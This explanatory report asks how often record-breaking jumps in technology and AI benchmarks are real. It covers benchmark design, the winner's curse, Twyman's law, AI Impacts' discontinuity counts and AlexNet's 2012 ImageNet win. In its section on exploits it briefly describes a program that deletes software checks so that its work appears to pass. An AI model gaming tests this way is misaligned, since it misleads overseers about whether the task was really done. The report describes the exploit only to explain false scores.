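# Large jumps over a record in technology and AI: how often they are real, and what it costs to dismiss them

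## What is a large jump over a record, and why is it distrusted?

A record is the best result anyone has achieved so far, such as the longest bridge span, the fastest Atlantic crossing, or the highest share of test questions a computer program has answered correctly. Most new records beat the old one by a little. A jump is a rare result that beats the record by far more than earlier results did. People who work with measurements tend to distrust jumps, because a measurement error can produce a startling number much more easily than a breakthrough can. They are often right, but some jumps are real. Two examples are AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, and AlphaFold 2, which outdid every rival at predicting the shapes of proteins in the CASP14 contest in 2020.

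In this report, a jump is real if the ability or quantity that the measure's designers wanted to track has also jumped, and false if only the score has.

### Benchmarks and blind tests

A computer program's ability to recognise objects or repair software is harder to measure than the span of a bridge. Researchers usually compare systems with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency. DARPA had paid for years of grand promises about machine translation and machine vision, with no good way of telling whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it switched to narrow, concrete problems. Researchers received one set of data for building their systems, which were then scored on new data. Modern benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public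 ranking of the scores.

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare a benchmark to an intelligence test, since in both the score is evidence about something else and the inference needs support. A score justifies concluding that a system will do equally well on new tasks of the same kind if the test data are independent of the system, randomly sampled from those tasks, and numerous enough. If any of these conditions fails, the score can rise without any improvement in the ability.

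A blind test secures independence because entrants cannot see the answers when they submit. When a benchmark's answers are published, outsiders have to trust that no developer used them, deliberately or through carelessness. A blind test leaves them much less to take on trust, but it can still have too few questions or badly chosen ones.

A jump is impossible on some benchmarks because the leading systems already score close to the attainable maximum. Such a benchmark is called saturated, and it no longer separates those systems. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that was once a standard test for new methods, the best accuracy is now about 99.87%.

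### Measuring a jump in years

Whether a lead counts as a large jump depends on how much the record has usually risen on that measure. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks, the top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 percentage points (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026, *SOTA or Luck?*). A ten-point lead would have been a jump there, but it would be routine on a young benchmark where every entry gains about that much.

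One way to bring the history in is to ask how early a result came. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological progress for what it may imply about AI, defines a discontinuity in this way: progress far above what the earlier trend would have led one to expect, measured in the years by which it arrived ahead of time. The worked example in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) runs as follows. Five years ago the record stood at 600 units, and it had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, which at the old rate is 100 years of progress. Five years have actually passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. As a formula:

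years early = (new record − old record) ÷ (past progress per year) − years elapsed

Because of the subtraction at the end, the formula counts only progress that arrives early. If a record stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once, the formula gives zero. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large.

The difficult part is estimating "past progress per year", which requires fitting a trend to old data. Suppose a record stood at 100 units in 1980 and 400 in 2000, and a new result in 2005 reaches 1,600. If the trend is linear, the record was gaining 15 units a year, so the new gain of 1,200 units is worth 80 years of progress. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 75 years. If the trend is exponential, the record was doubling every ten years, so going from 400 to 1,600 is worth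 20 years and the discontinuity is only 15. Both curves pass exactly through the two earlier points, so the data don't favour either. A third point could settle it, since a record of 250 in 1990 would fit the straight line and 200 would fit the doubling curve. With only one earlier point, there is no trend to fit and the discontinuity can't be calculated.

In real cases, the choice of trend can matter even more. The *Great Eastern* was an extraordinarily large nineteenth-century steamship. AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in those warships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The 11 and 13 depend on whether size is measured by tonnage or displacement.

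The researchers handled this largely by judgement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says they treated a trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases, and excluded any point with fewer than two predecessors. They used the label "robust" for a discontinuity that departs clearly from a well-formed trend, since a new point can easily miss a line drawn through a few scattered points. Of the 88 discontinuities of ten years or more that they found, they judged only 20 robust. A figure such as "95 years early" is best read together with the curve and the number of points behind it.

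### How a score can jump alone

False jumps come from honest error, from exploits and from selective reporting.

Honest error covers faulty instruments, software bugs and bad luck in the sample. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025) describe a case from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation tested a donation box with rounded corners against one with square corners, and the rounding seemed to make a difference of minus 15%. The staff found this implausibly large, so they called in an outside statistician, who noticed that the two groups of visitors were unequal. A bug had let one group's share of the data drift between 50% and 100% when it should have stayed at 50%.

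An exploit is a way of using a flaw in a test to score well without doing the task. For example, a program that has to make software pass its checks might delete the checks. A cruder exploit is to train a system on the benchmark's own questions, so that it recalls answers it should have worked out. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats this as the most direct form of "benchmark gaming", and calculates for particular collections of datasets how many a developer would have to train on to reach the top of the ranking. Exploits can also be accidental, as when test questions slip into a large body of training data.

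Selective reporting can mislead even when every score is sound, because the public sees only some of the scores. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and it has no bearing on whether the objection to the practice is valid.

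How to detect a false jump depends on its cause. Repeating the measurement on fresh data exposes a score that was due to chance, but not a program that deletes its checks, because that program will score just as well the second time.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Selective reporting works because of a statistical effect that also occurs when everyone is honest. A score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, since some systems happen to get questions that suit them. Choosing the highest of many scores favors both, so the winner has probably had good luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

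Suppose ten systems would each solve 70% of an endless supply of tasks, and each is tested on its own random 500. Chance alone will typically move a score about 2 points up or down, and the highest of the ten scores will average about 73%. The apparent leader is no better than the rest, so its next score will most likely be lower.

On a real leaderboard all the systems face the same tasks, so they share some of the luck and the leader gains less from it. Xu and colleagues estimated this gain by repeatedly drawing random subsets of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the systems on each subset, and measuring how far the winner's score there exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. For the two systems that tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, the estimated inflation was 0.9 points, which is larger than 7 of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated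 inflation for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Sampling luck can therefore account for many of the narrow leads that developers announce as a new state of the art. It can hardly account for a ten-point lead on 500 tasks, so doubts about such a lead have to rest on a bug, an exploit or some other fault.

Luck alone can produce a jump when a test has few tasks. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small set of questions. The final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

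A web design study published in 2023 reported that rounding the corners of a button raised the click rate by 55%, based on 919 visits and roughly 53 clicks against 32. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three commercial websites with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each. They measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them clearly different from zero. The original experiment was so small that only a large difference could be statistically significant, so if the true effect was small, any significant increase would exaggerate it. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if the true effect were 2%, already generous for a change of this kind, a significant increase in so small a sample would overstate it by a factor of about 28.

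### Twyman's law and the two mistakes

Twyman's law is a maxim among data analysts that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. Tony Twyman worked on measuring British television and radio audiences from the 1950s onwards, and Daily Research News Online's *Obituary* (2014) describes him as a dominant figure in its methods. He apparently never wrote the law down, according to the textbook chapter *Twyman's Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness* (2020), and several versions of it circulate.

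The law is based on how common each possible explanation is. If the number of people using a website doubles overnight, a counting fault is the more likely explanation, because such faults are fairly common and overnight doublings are very rare. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) applied the law to a published claim that a new page design had raised a site's conversion rate by 337%. The conversion rate is the share of visitors who take the step the site's owner wants, and it was 3 of 82 on the old page and 12 of 75 on the new one. The researchers had been involved in tens of thousands of such experiments at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft and had never seen an improvement anywhere near that size. They calculated that the result was more likely false than true, even on favourable assumptions.

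This argument rests on a base rate, which is how often something is true across a whole class of cases. Enormous gains from changes to web pages are very rare, so Twyman's law is strong there. It may be stronger or weaker for bridges, explosives or AI systems, where large real gains may be more or less common. In any field, the word "usually" in the law allows for exceptions.

Someone who faces a startling result can make two mistakes. One is to accept a false jump, which statisticians call a false positive or type I error. "Power posing" is a damaging example. A 2010 experiment on 42 students seemed to show that standing in a confident posture for a minute or so changed people's hormone levels and appetite for risk. A larger study failed to reproduce the effect in 2015, and the experiment's lead author wrote in 2016 that she no longer believed in it. By then the effect had been promoted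 in a best-selling book and a talk. People have now played the talk more than 74 million times, and Kohavi and colleagues estimate that it still gets over 5,700 plays a day.

The opposite mistake is to reject a real jump, which is called a false negative or type II error. The form that matters most here is dismissal, which means treating a jump as false without checking it. The harm is harder to see, because a result that nobody follows up leaves little trace. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes a similar case at Microsoft's search engine Bing, where a simple change to how ads were displayed, worth over $100 million a year, waited months to be tried. The change was an untested idea rather than a result that someone refused to believe, but the loss is of the same kind.

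If readers can only believe or disbelieve a reported jump, setting a higher bar for belief means they accept fewer false jumps but reject more real ones. Testing the claim can reduce both errors. Kohavi and colleagues thought the 55% figure for rounded buttons was implausible from the start, but they tested it anyway. They explained that if the gain had really been 55%, their largest experiment would have shown it so clearly that they would have believed it even if they had initially given it a one-in-a-million chance.

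## How often has technology advanced in large jumps?

Twyman's law is strongest where large real gains are very rare, so applying it to technology requires a rough idea of how often technologies have jumped. Most of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In the trends it studied, roughly one new data point in seventy was a clear jump of a century or more. Such jumps are uncommon, but not rare enough to rule out in advance.

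### How AI Impacts made its count

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. Its researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise. For each suggestion they took up, they looked for a related quantity they could measure. For the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibres from the seeds, this could be the pounds of cotton one person ginned in a day, or the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton. The choice often depended on which figures they could find. They dropped many suggestions for lack of data, and around fifty were still untouched or unfinished in 2019. They also skipped measures nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because they expected many meaningless jumps in them.

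That left 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of the tallest buildings to American deaths from syphilis. The researchers calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new data point came. Katja Grace, one of the main authors, then judged which discontinuities were robust, meaning clearly outside that trend.

| | All (10 years or more) | Large (100 years or more) | Robust | Robust and large |
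|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

One event can produce discontinuities in several trends. For example, a tower can break the records for both buildings and structures. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, and the 14 robust large ones came from ten. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the ten: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7.

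On average across the trends, 1.4% of new data points were robust large discontinuities, and these accounted for 14% of total progress. In the 12 trends that had at least one, they made up 4.9% of new data points and 38% of progress, so even there most progress came in smaller or less clear-cut steps.

### Jumps of a century or more

Nuclear weapons are usually the first example people think of. Engineers rate an explosive by its relative effectiveness, which is the mass of TNT needed to match one unit of its mass. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from around 0.5 to around 2, which is two doublings. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki in 1945, reached about 4,500, or eleven more doublings. On these round figures, those would have taken 5,000 to 6,000 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts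 the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. The jump remains under any reasonable choice of curve, and it stays above 3,000 years if the trend is linear or if the calculation leaves out early gunpowder.

The likely cause is a natural gap between chemical energy, which earlier explosives released, and nuclear energy. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that nuclear energy is typically about a hundred thousand times greater for the same mass, and that no sources fill the three orders of magnitude between the strongest chemical source and the weakest nuclear one. Weapon designers therefore had no materials that would let them cross the gap in small steps.

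On AI Impacts' estimates, though, the first nuclear weapons show no jump in explosive power per dollar. An early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, in 2014 dollars, or about $111,000 on average when the factories and research behind it are included. TNT itself cost around $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough, and it favours TNT because the conventional figure covers only the explosive material while the nuclear figure covers more of the weapon.

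The size of the jump from the 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable also depended on what the researchers chose to measure. Until then, the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic was by ship, which took over a week. The cable took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, and it failed within weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a 140-character message as its standard, a choice the researchers call somewhat arbitrary, and on that measure the cable came 2,085 years early. But the cable was so slow that a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words, as Grace notes. It would not have broken the record if the standard had been a long letter. Restricting the measure to the Atlantic also made a jump more likely, because telegraphs already worked on land but didn't count until one crossed the ocean.

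The 1919 flight followed the same pattern. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic nonstop. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liners would average by 1909. Grace estimates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The converted bomber that made the crossing in 1919 was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so sixteen years of steady gains appeared in the record in one day. AI Impacts measures this as a discontinuity of 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic.

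Some jumps of this kind were predictable. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can only cross an ocean if it is travelling very fast when its engines stop. Grace puts the minimum at about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic crossing, at a time when the fastest aircraft in the series flew at 288 knots. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, so someone following both could have foreseen that the record would leap once rockets had the range. The Soviet R-7 made that leap in 1957, about 500 years ahead of the previous trend.

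Superconductors are the easiest case to check by hand. They carry electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and researchers want that temperature to be as high as possible. The record had risen slowly from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to just under 30, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out going much higher. In 1986 a new kind of ceramic reached 35 kelvin, and in 1987 YBa2Cu3O7 reached 93. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the earlier rate of progress as 0.41 kelvin a year. At that rate, the 58-kelvin gain between 1986 and 1987 equals about 141 years of progress, which is 140 more than the one year it took.

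The material that overturned the theory was thus not the one that made the large jump. At 35 kelvin it was 26 years ahead of the earlier trend, but Grace does not count that as robust because the trend was uneven. The material mattered because progress then sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year as researchers tried similar ones.

Growth often speeds up after a jump. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed fairly sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters who treat a jump as a one-off will often be surprised again soon.

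### Trends that did not jump

Computer chess improved enormously without any single jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard hardware and rates them on the Elo scale used for human players. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracked the top rating from 1984 to 2018, a period that includes Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was a purpose-built IBM machine and the ratings cover programs on ordinary computers, so the smooth trend is weak evidence about Deep Blue itself. It does suggest that programs in general can improve steadily even as one machine reaches a famous milestone.

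The largest jump in the Swedish chess ratings, equal to four years of progress, came in 2008 and was partly spurious. The association that compiles the ratings began running some programs on a faster computer just as a stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also rose sharply, so the new program was a real advance. But the Swedish jump exceeded the others by roughly 120 points, which is how much the average program on the Swedish list gained. The faster computer probably accounts for that difference.

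The usual measure of progress in telecommunications is the amount of data a system carries per second multiplied by the distance it can carry it. By this measure, optical fibre was a jump of less than ten years of progress, judged against a curve that allows for the growth rate having already been rising. The jump would be 27 years if the earlier trend was exponential, but AI Impacts prefers the first curve in *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) because it fits the data better. The researchers also suspect that their data omit some of the better copper cables and some of the poorer early fibres. They think that with those included, fibre was probably no more than twice as good as what it replaced, which is about six years of progress. Since January 2023 the page has carried a notice that it contains uncorrected errors, which AI Impacts thinks are unlikely to affect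 the conclusion.

AI Impacts found no discontinuity for particle accelerators on any of the three measures it tried. It also found none for AlexNet, although that trend was only two years long, or, perhaps most surprisingly, for penicillin. The researchers looked at syphilis because penicillin was a major treatment for it. American deaths from the disease fell steeply around the time penicillin was introduced, but they fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. Grace tentatively concludes that penicillin was not much more effective than the previous drug for patients who completed the treatment. Penicillin was far less unpleasant to take, but no one had kept a long numerical record of how unpleasant the treatments were.

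### Why single features jumped more often

AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measured. A feature is a desirable characteristic that falls well short of the overall purpose of the effort, such as the size of a ship. A performance proxy comes close to that purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day. The 16 trends in product features contained 73 of the 88 discontinuities, an average of 4.6 each, and 32 of those 73 were large. The six performance proxies for products contained two discontinuities in total, and neither was large.

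One plausible reason is that a designer can push a single feature very far by giving up others. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but Grace reports that it ran at a loss for years and apparently never filled its holds. The Paris Gun fired shells some 25 miles up, when the previous record known to AI Impacts was about one mile. Its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly, and it was accurate enough only to hit a city, but these drawbacks were acceptable because its makers wanted to frighten Parisians. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone had a reason to build one.

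This kind of trade is harder to make when the measure is overall performance. An enormous but unprofitable ship sets a record for size, but it could well be a step backwards in cost per passenger. Overall performance also tends to depend on many parts, so a large improvement in one part may improve the whole only a little.

The counts of 73 and 2 exaggerate the contrast. Features are easier to measure, so historians have left longer records of them, which makes jumps easier to find. Three subjects also account for at least 45 of the 88 discontinuities. Royal Navy warships supplied 17, bridge spans supplied eight, and four overlapping measures of tall structures supplied at least five each, often counting the same pyramid or tower several times. Comparing the share of trends with at least one discontinuity reduces the effect of this repetition. That share was 81% for product features and 33%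 for performance proxies, which is a much smaller gap in the same direction, though there were only six performance proxies.

### How far the counts can be trusted

AI Impacts chose trends that someone thought might have jumped, and it says its rates are at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. The selection bias may be milder than this suggests, because people were poor at guessing where the jumps were. Penicillin and Eli Whitney's cotton gin were natural suggestions, but neither produced a robust discontinuity. Grace adds that the team found many discontinuities where it was not particularly looking for them. AI Impacts may also have missed some discontinuities, because it studied some trends for only part of their history.

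The choice of curve matters most for ships. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) found 11 discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, treating growth as linear at first and exponential later. Every one of them vanishes if the trend is a hyperbola of this form, where c and d are constants chosen to fit the data:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

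On this curve, growth accelerates until the predicted tonnage becomes infinite in about 1869. Ships of every size are therefore expected by then, so a ship's lead can't exceed the number of years between its launch and that date. The *Great Eastern* was launched in 1858, so its lead falls from about 400 years to 11, the maximum possible on this curve.

The hyperbola fits the past well but failed as a forecast. Shipbuilders did not produce a longer ship than the *Great Eastern* until 1899, so the hyperbola is weak evidence that nothing unusual happened. The exponential curve was wrong by ten years or more eleven times, always in the same direction, so the curve itself is probably at fault. The tonnage figures are therefore better evidence of accelerating growth than of eleven separate breakthroughs. The choice of model also matters in *Discontinuous Progress*, in which the forecaster Nuño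 Sempere studied the fastest journeys around the world. A record-breaking flight in 1931 was either 11 or 40.5 years early, depending on the model.

Gaps in the data tend to create apparent jumps. If historians have lost the records of three small improvements, the fourth looks as large as all four combined. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that Whitney's machine of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend. Two obscure gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead, but the researchers warn that this could easily be because they don't know what came before. The same caution applies to book production, where the data are somewhat noisy and have only one point every fifty or a hundred years, so a point will sometimes be a century off the curve by accident.

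Such cases inflate the count of 88 much more than the count of ten, because Grace's judgement of robustness was meant to remove them. She expects errors in many details, but would be surprised if better data added or removed more than three of the ten events. She is assessing her own judgements, so her estimate would be more convincing if a second person had classified the same cases independently.

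A more basic objection is that progress can be gradual in the data but abrupt for the people it affects. A commenter on Sempere's later essay, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, argued that enough archival work can make almost any development look continuous, and asked whether progress in large ships seemed continuous to the Aztecs. This is a fair criticism of using such surveys to predict how disruptive a technology will be. It is a weaker criticism of using them to judge whether a surprising measurement is plausible, because that measurement should be compared with previous ones.

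### Sempere's fifty technologies

To avoid a sample picked for its jumps, Sempere took 50 technologies, ranging from aviation to candles, from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and read about each one. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve technologies, or 24% of the sample, had a discontinuity he called big. They include printing, aluminium refining, aviation, radar and the transistor.

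His sample is better than AI Impacts' for estimating a base rate, but his measurements are much weaker. He relied mostly on the Wikipedia articles and his own impression, set no threshold in years, and acknowledges that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. To make the figures comparable, he assumed that a closer investigation would confirm one in three of his big discontinuities as large and robust. That gives 4 technologies in 50, or 8%, which he rounds to about 10%. He also suspects that AI Impacts' robustness test is too strict, since it excludes the fall in book prices after the printing press.

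The assumption of one in three was a guess, but the overlap between the two projects offers a small check on it. A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the group had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies, seven of which Sempere had listed as plausibly big discontinuities. AI Impacts had found large, robust discontinuities in three. If the same share of his 12 passed, three in seven, the total would be about five in 50, close to his own estimate. Seven cases are too few to settle the rate, and AI Impacts may have picked them because they looked promising.

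The same reply pointed out that a broad category such as "robotics", which covers hundreds of devices, has more chances to contain a jump than a narrow one such as "condoms", which covers one. Sempere rechecked his data and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones. Medium-sized discontinuities were more common in the broad categories, at 29% against 10%.

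### What base rate to use

If we know nothing else about a technological trend, a reasonable estimate is that it has about a one in ten chance of containing a clear jump of a century or more of progress somewhere in its history. AI Impacts' 32% is a rough ceiling for that estimate. The chance that any particular new record is such a jump is much lower. The survey's figure of 1.4% is probably too high for an ordinary trend, since it comes from trends that people suspected of jumping.

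These rates transfer poorly to AI benchmarks. Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of even ten years. On a benchmark scored out of 100, a ten-year discontinuity may be impossible. If the record stands at 40% and has been rising by ten points a year, a perfect score tomorrow would be only six years early. A lack of discontinuities on young, fast-moving benchmarks may therefore reflect the limit on scores more than the technology. Xu and colleagues' count of small rises on SWE-bench Verified covers one year on one benchmark, which is too little to show how often a ten-point step occurs.

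Sempere adjusted his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of a large and robust discontinuity at some point, though he says he did not reach this figure in a principled way. He was influenced by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had ten times as many parameters as the largest earlier model. Commenters replied that GPT-3 continued an existing trend in how well such models predict text, and that any leap in size came from a leap in spending. One pointed out that GPT-3 could still have been a discontinuity in some other ability, such as writing code. No one in the exchange offered a measurement that could settle the question.

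AI Impacts built its trends from the best figures it was confident of, and for cotton gins it set aside claims it did not find credible. Its 1.4% is therefore the share of accepted records that were large jumps. Estimating the share of claimed large jumps that are real would also require knowing how often errors and exploits produce a startling score.

Suppose developers announce 1,000 new records and 14 of them are real large jumps. If 1% of the other announcements contain a fault that makes them look equally large, there will be about ten false jumps, and most of the apparent jumps will be real. If 10% do, there will be about 99 false jumps, and only about one apparent jump in eight will be real, even though real jumps are equally common in both cases.

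## Was AlexNet's win at ImageNet in 2012 a discontinuity?

By AI Impacts' measure, AlexNet was three to six years ahead of the earlier trend, short of the ten years needed for even a moderate discontinuity. It was still a real jump. It cut the contest's lowest error rate by more than a third in one year, with a method that most computer vision specialists did not expect to be competitive. Other teams then reproduced the result and improved on it substantially.

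### The contest and the result

ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million photographs from the web, which paid workers sorted into about 22,000 categories. In 2010 its creators began an annual contest on 1,000 categories, including geysers, ladles and more than a hundred kinds of dog. A program could make up to five guesses at what each photograph showed, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of the guesses matched the label. ImageNet (2012) allowed five guesses because a photograph could contain several objects but had only one label, and a program should not be penalized for also naming other objects in it.

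The 2012 contest was a blind test. In June the organisers released about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, and in July they released 100,000 test photographs without labels. Teams had until 30 September to submit their predictions and first saw results on 8 October, so they could not tune an entry by submitting it repeatedly, as Baidu did in 2015 in breach of the rules.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered as SuperVision and won. Their program, later called AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%. ImageNet's official results (2012) put a team based at the University of Tokyo second with 26.2%, followed by Oxford with 27.0% and a French group with 27.1%. These three rivals were within a point of one another, and AlexNet was almost eleven points ahead of the best of them. On 100,000 photographs, chance typically moves an error rate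 by little more than 0.1 points, so luck cannot explain the lead.

AlexNet's error is sometimes given as 16.4% rather than 15.3% because the team made two entries. The 16.4% entry averaged the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest's training photographs. The 15.3% entry added two networks that had first been trained to classify the whole ImageNet collection. The 16.4% figure is better for judging the method because that entry used no extra data, and it still led by almost ten percentage points.

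*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also reports that a single network had an error of 17.0% on the photographs from the 2010 contest, against 25.7% for the best result anyone else had published. The labels for 2010 were public, and Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton ran most of their experiments on that data, so they could have fitted the network to those photographs without meaning to. But a single network did about as well on the 2012 validation photographs, with an error of 18.2%, so any such effect was probably small.

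AlexNet also won a second task in 2012, in which a program had to name the object and draw a box around it. AlexNet failed on 33.5% of the photographs, and the Oxford team, which came second, failed on 50.0%.

### What the network did differently

The strongest rival programs started from features that people had designed, such as numerical descriptions of the edges and colours in small patches of an image. They condensed these into one long list of numbers for each image. Only the final step, which turned the list into a category, was learned from the labels. AlexNet learned every step from raw pixels to category.

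AlexNet is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result on. Training gradually adjusts these weights to reduce the network's errors. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole image, so the network does not have to learn to detect an edge separately in each part of the image. AlexNet has 60 million weights and five convolutional layers, followed by three layers in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards and went through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times.

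Convolutional networks were not new in 2012, and researchers had already trained some on graphics cards. A network of AlexNet's size was hard to train because training was slow and the network tended to overfit, which means memorizing the training examples without learning what they have in common. The Toronto team made training faster by using units that output zero for any negative input and leave positive inputs unchanged. In a trial on a smaller network, these reached the same training error six times faster than conventional units.

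To reduce overfitting, the team trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph. It also used dropout, a recent technique that switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others.

The paper reports several ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one component of a system to see how much worse it performs. The table also includes the effect of averaging, calculated from error rates elsewhere in the paper.

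| Component | Reduction in top-5 error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Averaging the predictions of five networks | 1.8 |
| Averaging over ten crops of each test photograph | 1.3 |
| Doubling the number of filters, using a second graphics card | 1.2 |
| Damping units whose neighbours are very active | 1.2 |
| Letting the regions that the network summarises overlap | 0.3 |

None of these comes close to explaining the lead. Without either kind of averaging, one network had an error of 18.3% on the 2010 photographs, more than seven points lower than the best earlier result. Depth also mattered. Removing any middle layer raised the error on the first guess by about two points, although each convolutional layer held no more than 1% of the weights.

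Most of the gain therefore seems to have come simply from training a large, deep network on many photographs. The ablations don't show how to break that gain down further. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that the network overfitted substantially without dropout or random crops, but they give no error rates for those versions, and they did not report training it on a fraction of the data. They found that their results improved as they made the network larger and trained it longer.

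Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) later called the ImageNet collection the essential missing ingredient. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives equal weight to CUDA, the platform Nvidia announced in 2006 to let programmers use its graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. Both accounts fit the experiments, since the network needed the photographs to learn from and the chips to process them in days.

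### Why specialists had doubted neural networks

Before 2012, most computer-vision researchers believed that people had to design a vision system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. In the prologue to their 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the field's leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, at about the time of their own win. They say it was rejected because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They sided with LeCun and do not quote the reviews, but if their account is right, the objection would have applied however well his system performed.

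The reluctance was older than that, and it affected what people chose to work on. In Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning*, a laboratory head recalls having to pressure students to study neural networks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, because they were afraid their papers would be rejected. People even joked that putting "neural networks" in a title lowered a paper's chances at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS).

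The sceptics had evidence on their side. LeCun himself says in the Deep Dojo collection that networks with many parameters were very hard to train, and that they learned the training set perfectly but overfitted. His group found ways to make them match, or nearly match, conventional systems, which gave others little reason to switch. Neural networks had excellent scores on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but vision researchers regarded it as a toy. One sceptic told Hinton that he would have to show results on the real-world datasets the field used.

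That demand was reasonable, and Hinton could meet it. Unlike the objection to LeCun's paper, as LeCun's allies describe it, the demand allowed for a result that would change the sceptic's mind. Until 2012, neural networks had no large lead on a benchmark the field respected, so most doubters were predicting how a method would perform rather than rejecting a result. Their prediction was wrong because they relied on experience with small datasets and slow computers.

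### How the result was received and checked

The contest's organisers presented the results at a workshop in Florence on 12 October 2012. Their slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012), show the best error falling from 28% in 2010 to 26% in 2011 and 16% in 2012. They list convolutional networks as the promising technique of 2012, in the same table as the techniques of the two previous years. On the next slide, the organisers ask whether to hold a contest in 2013.

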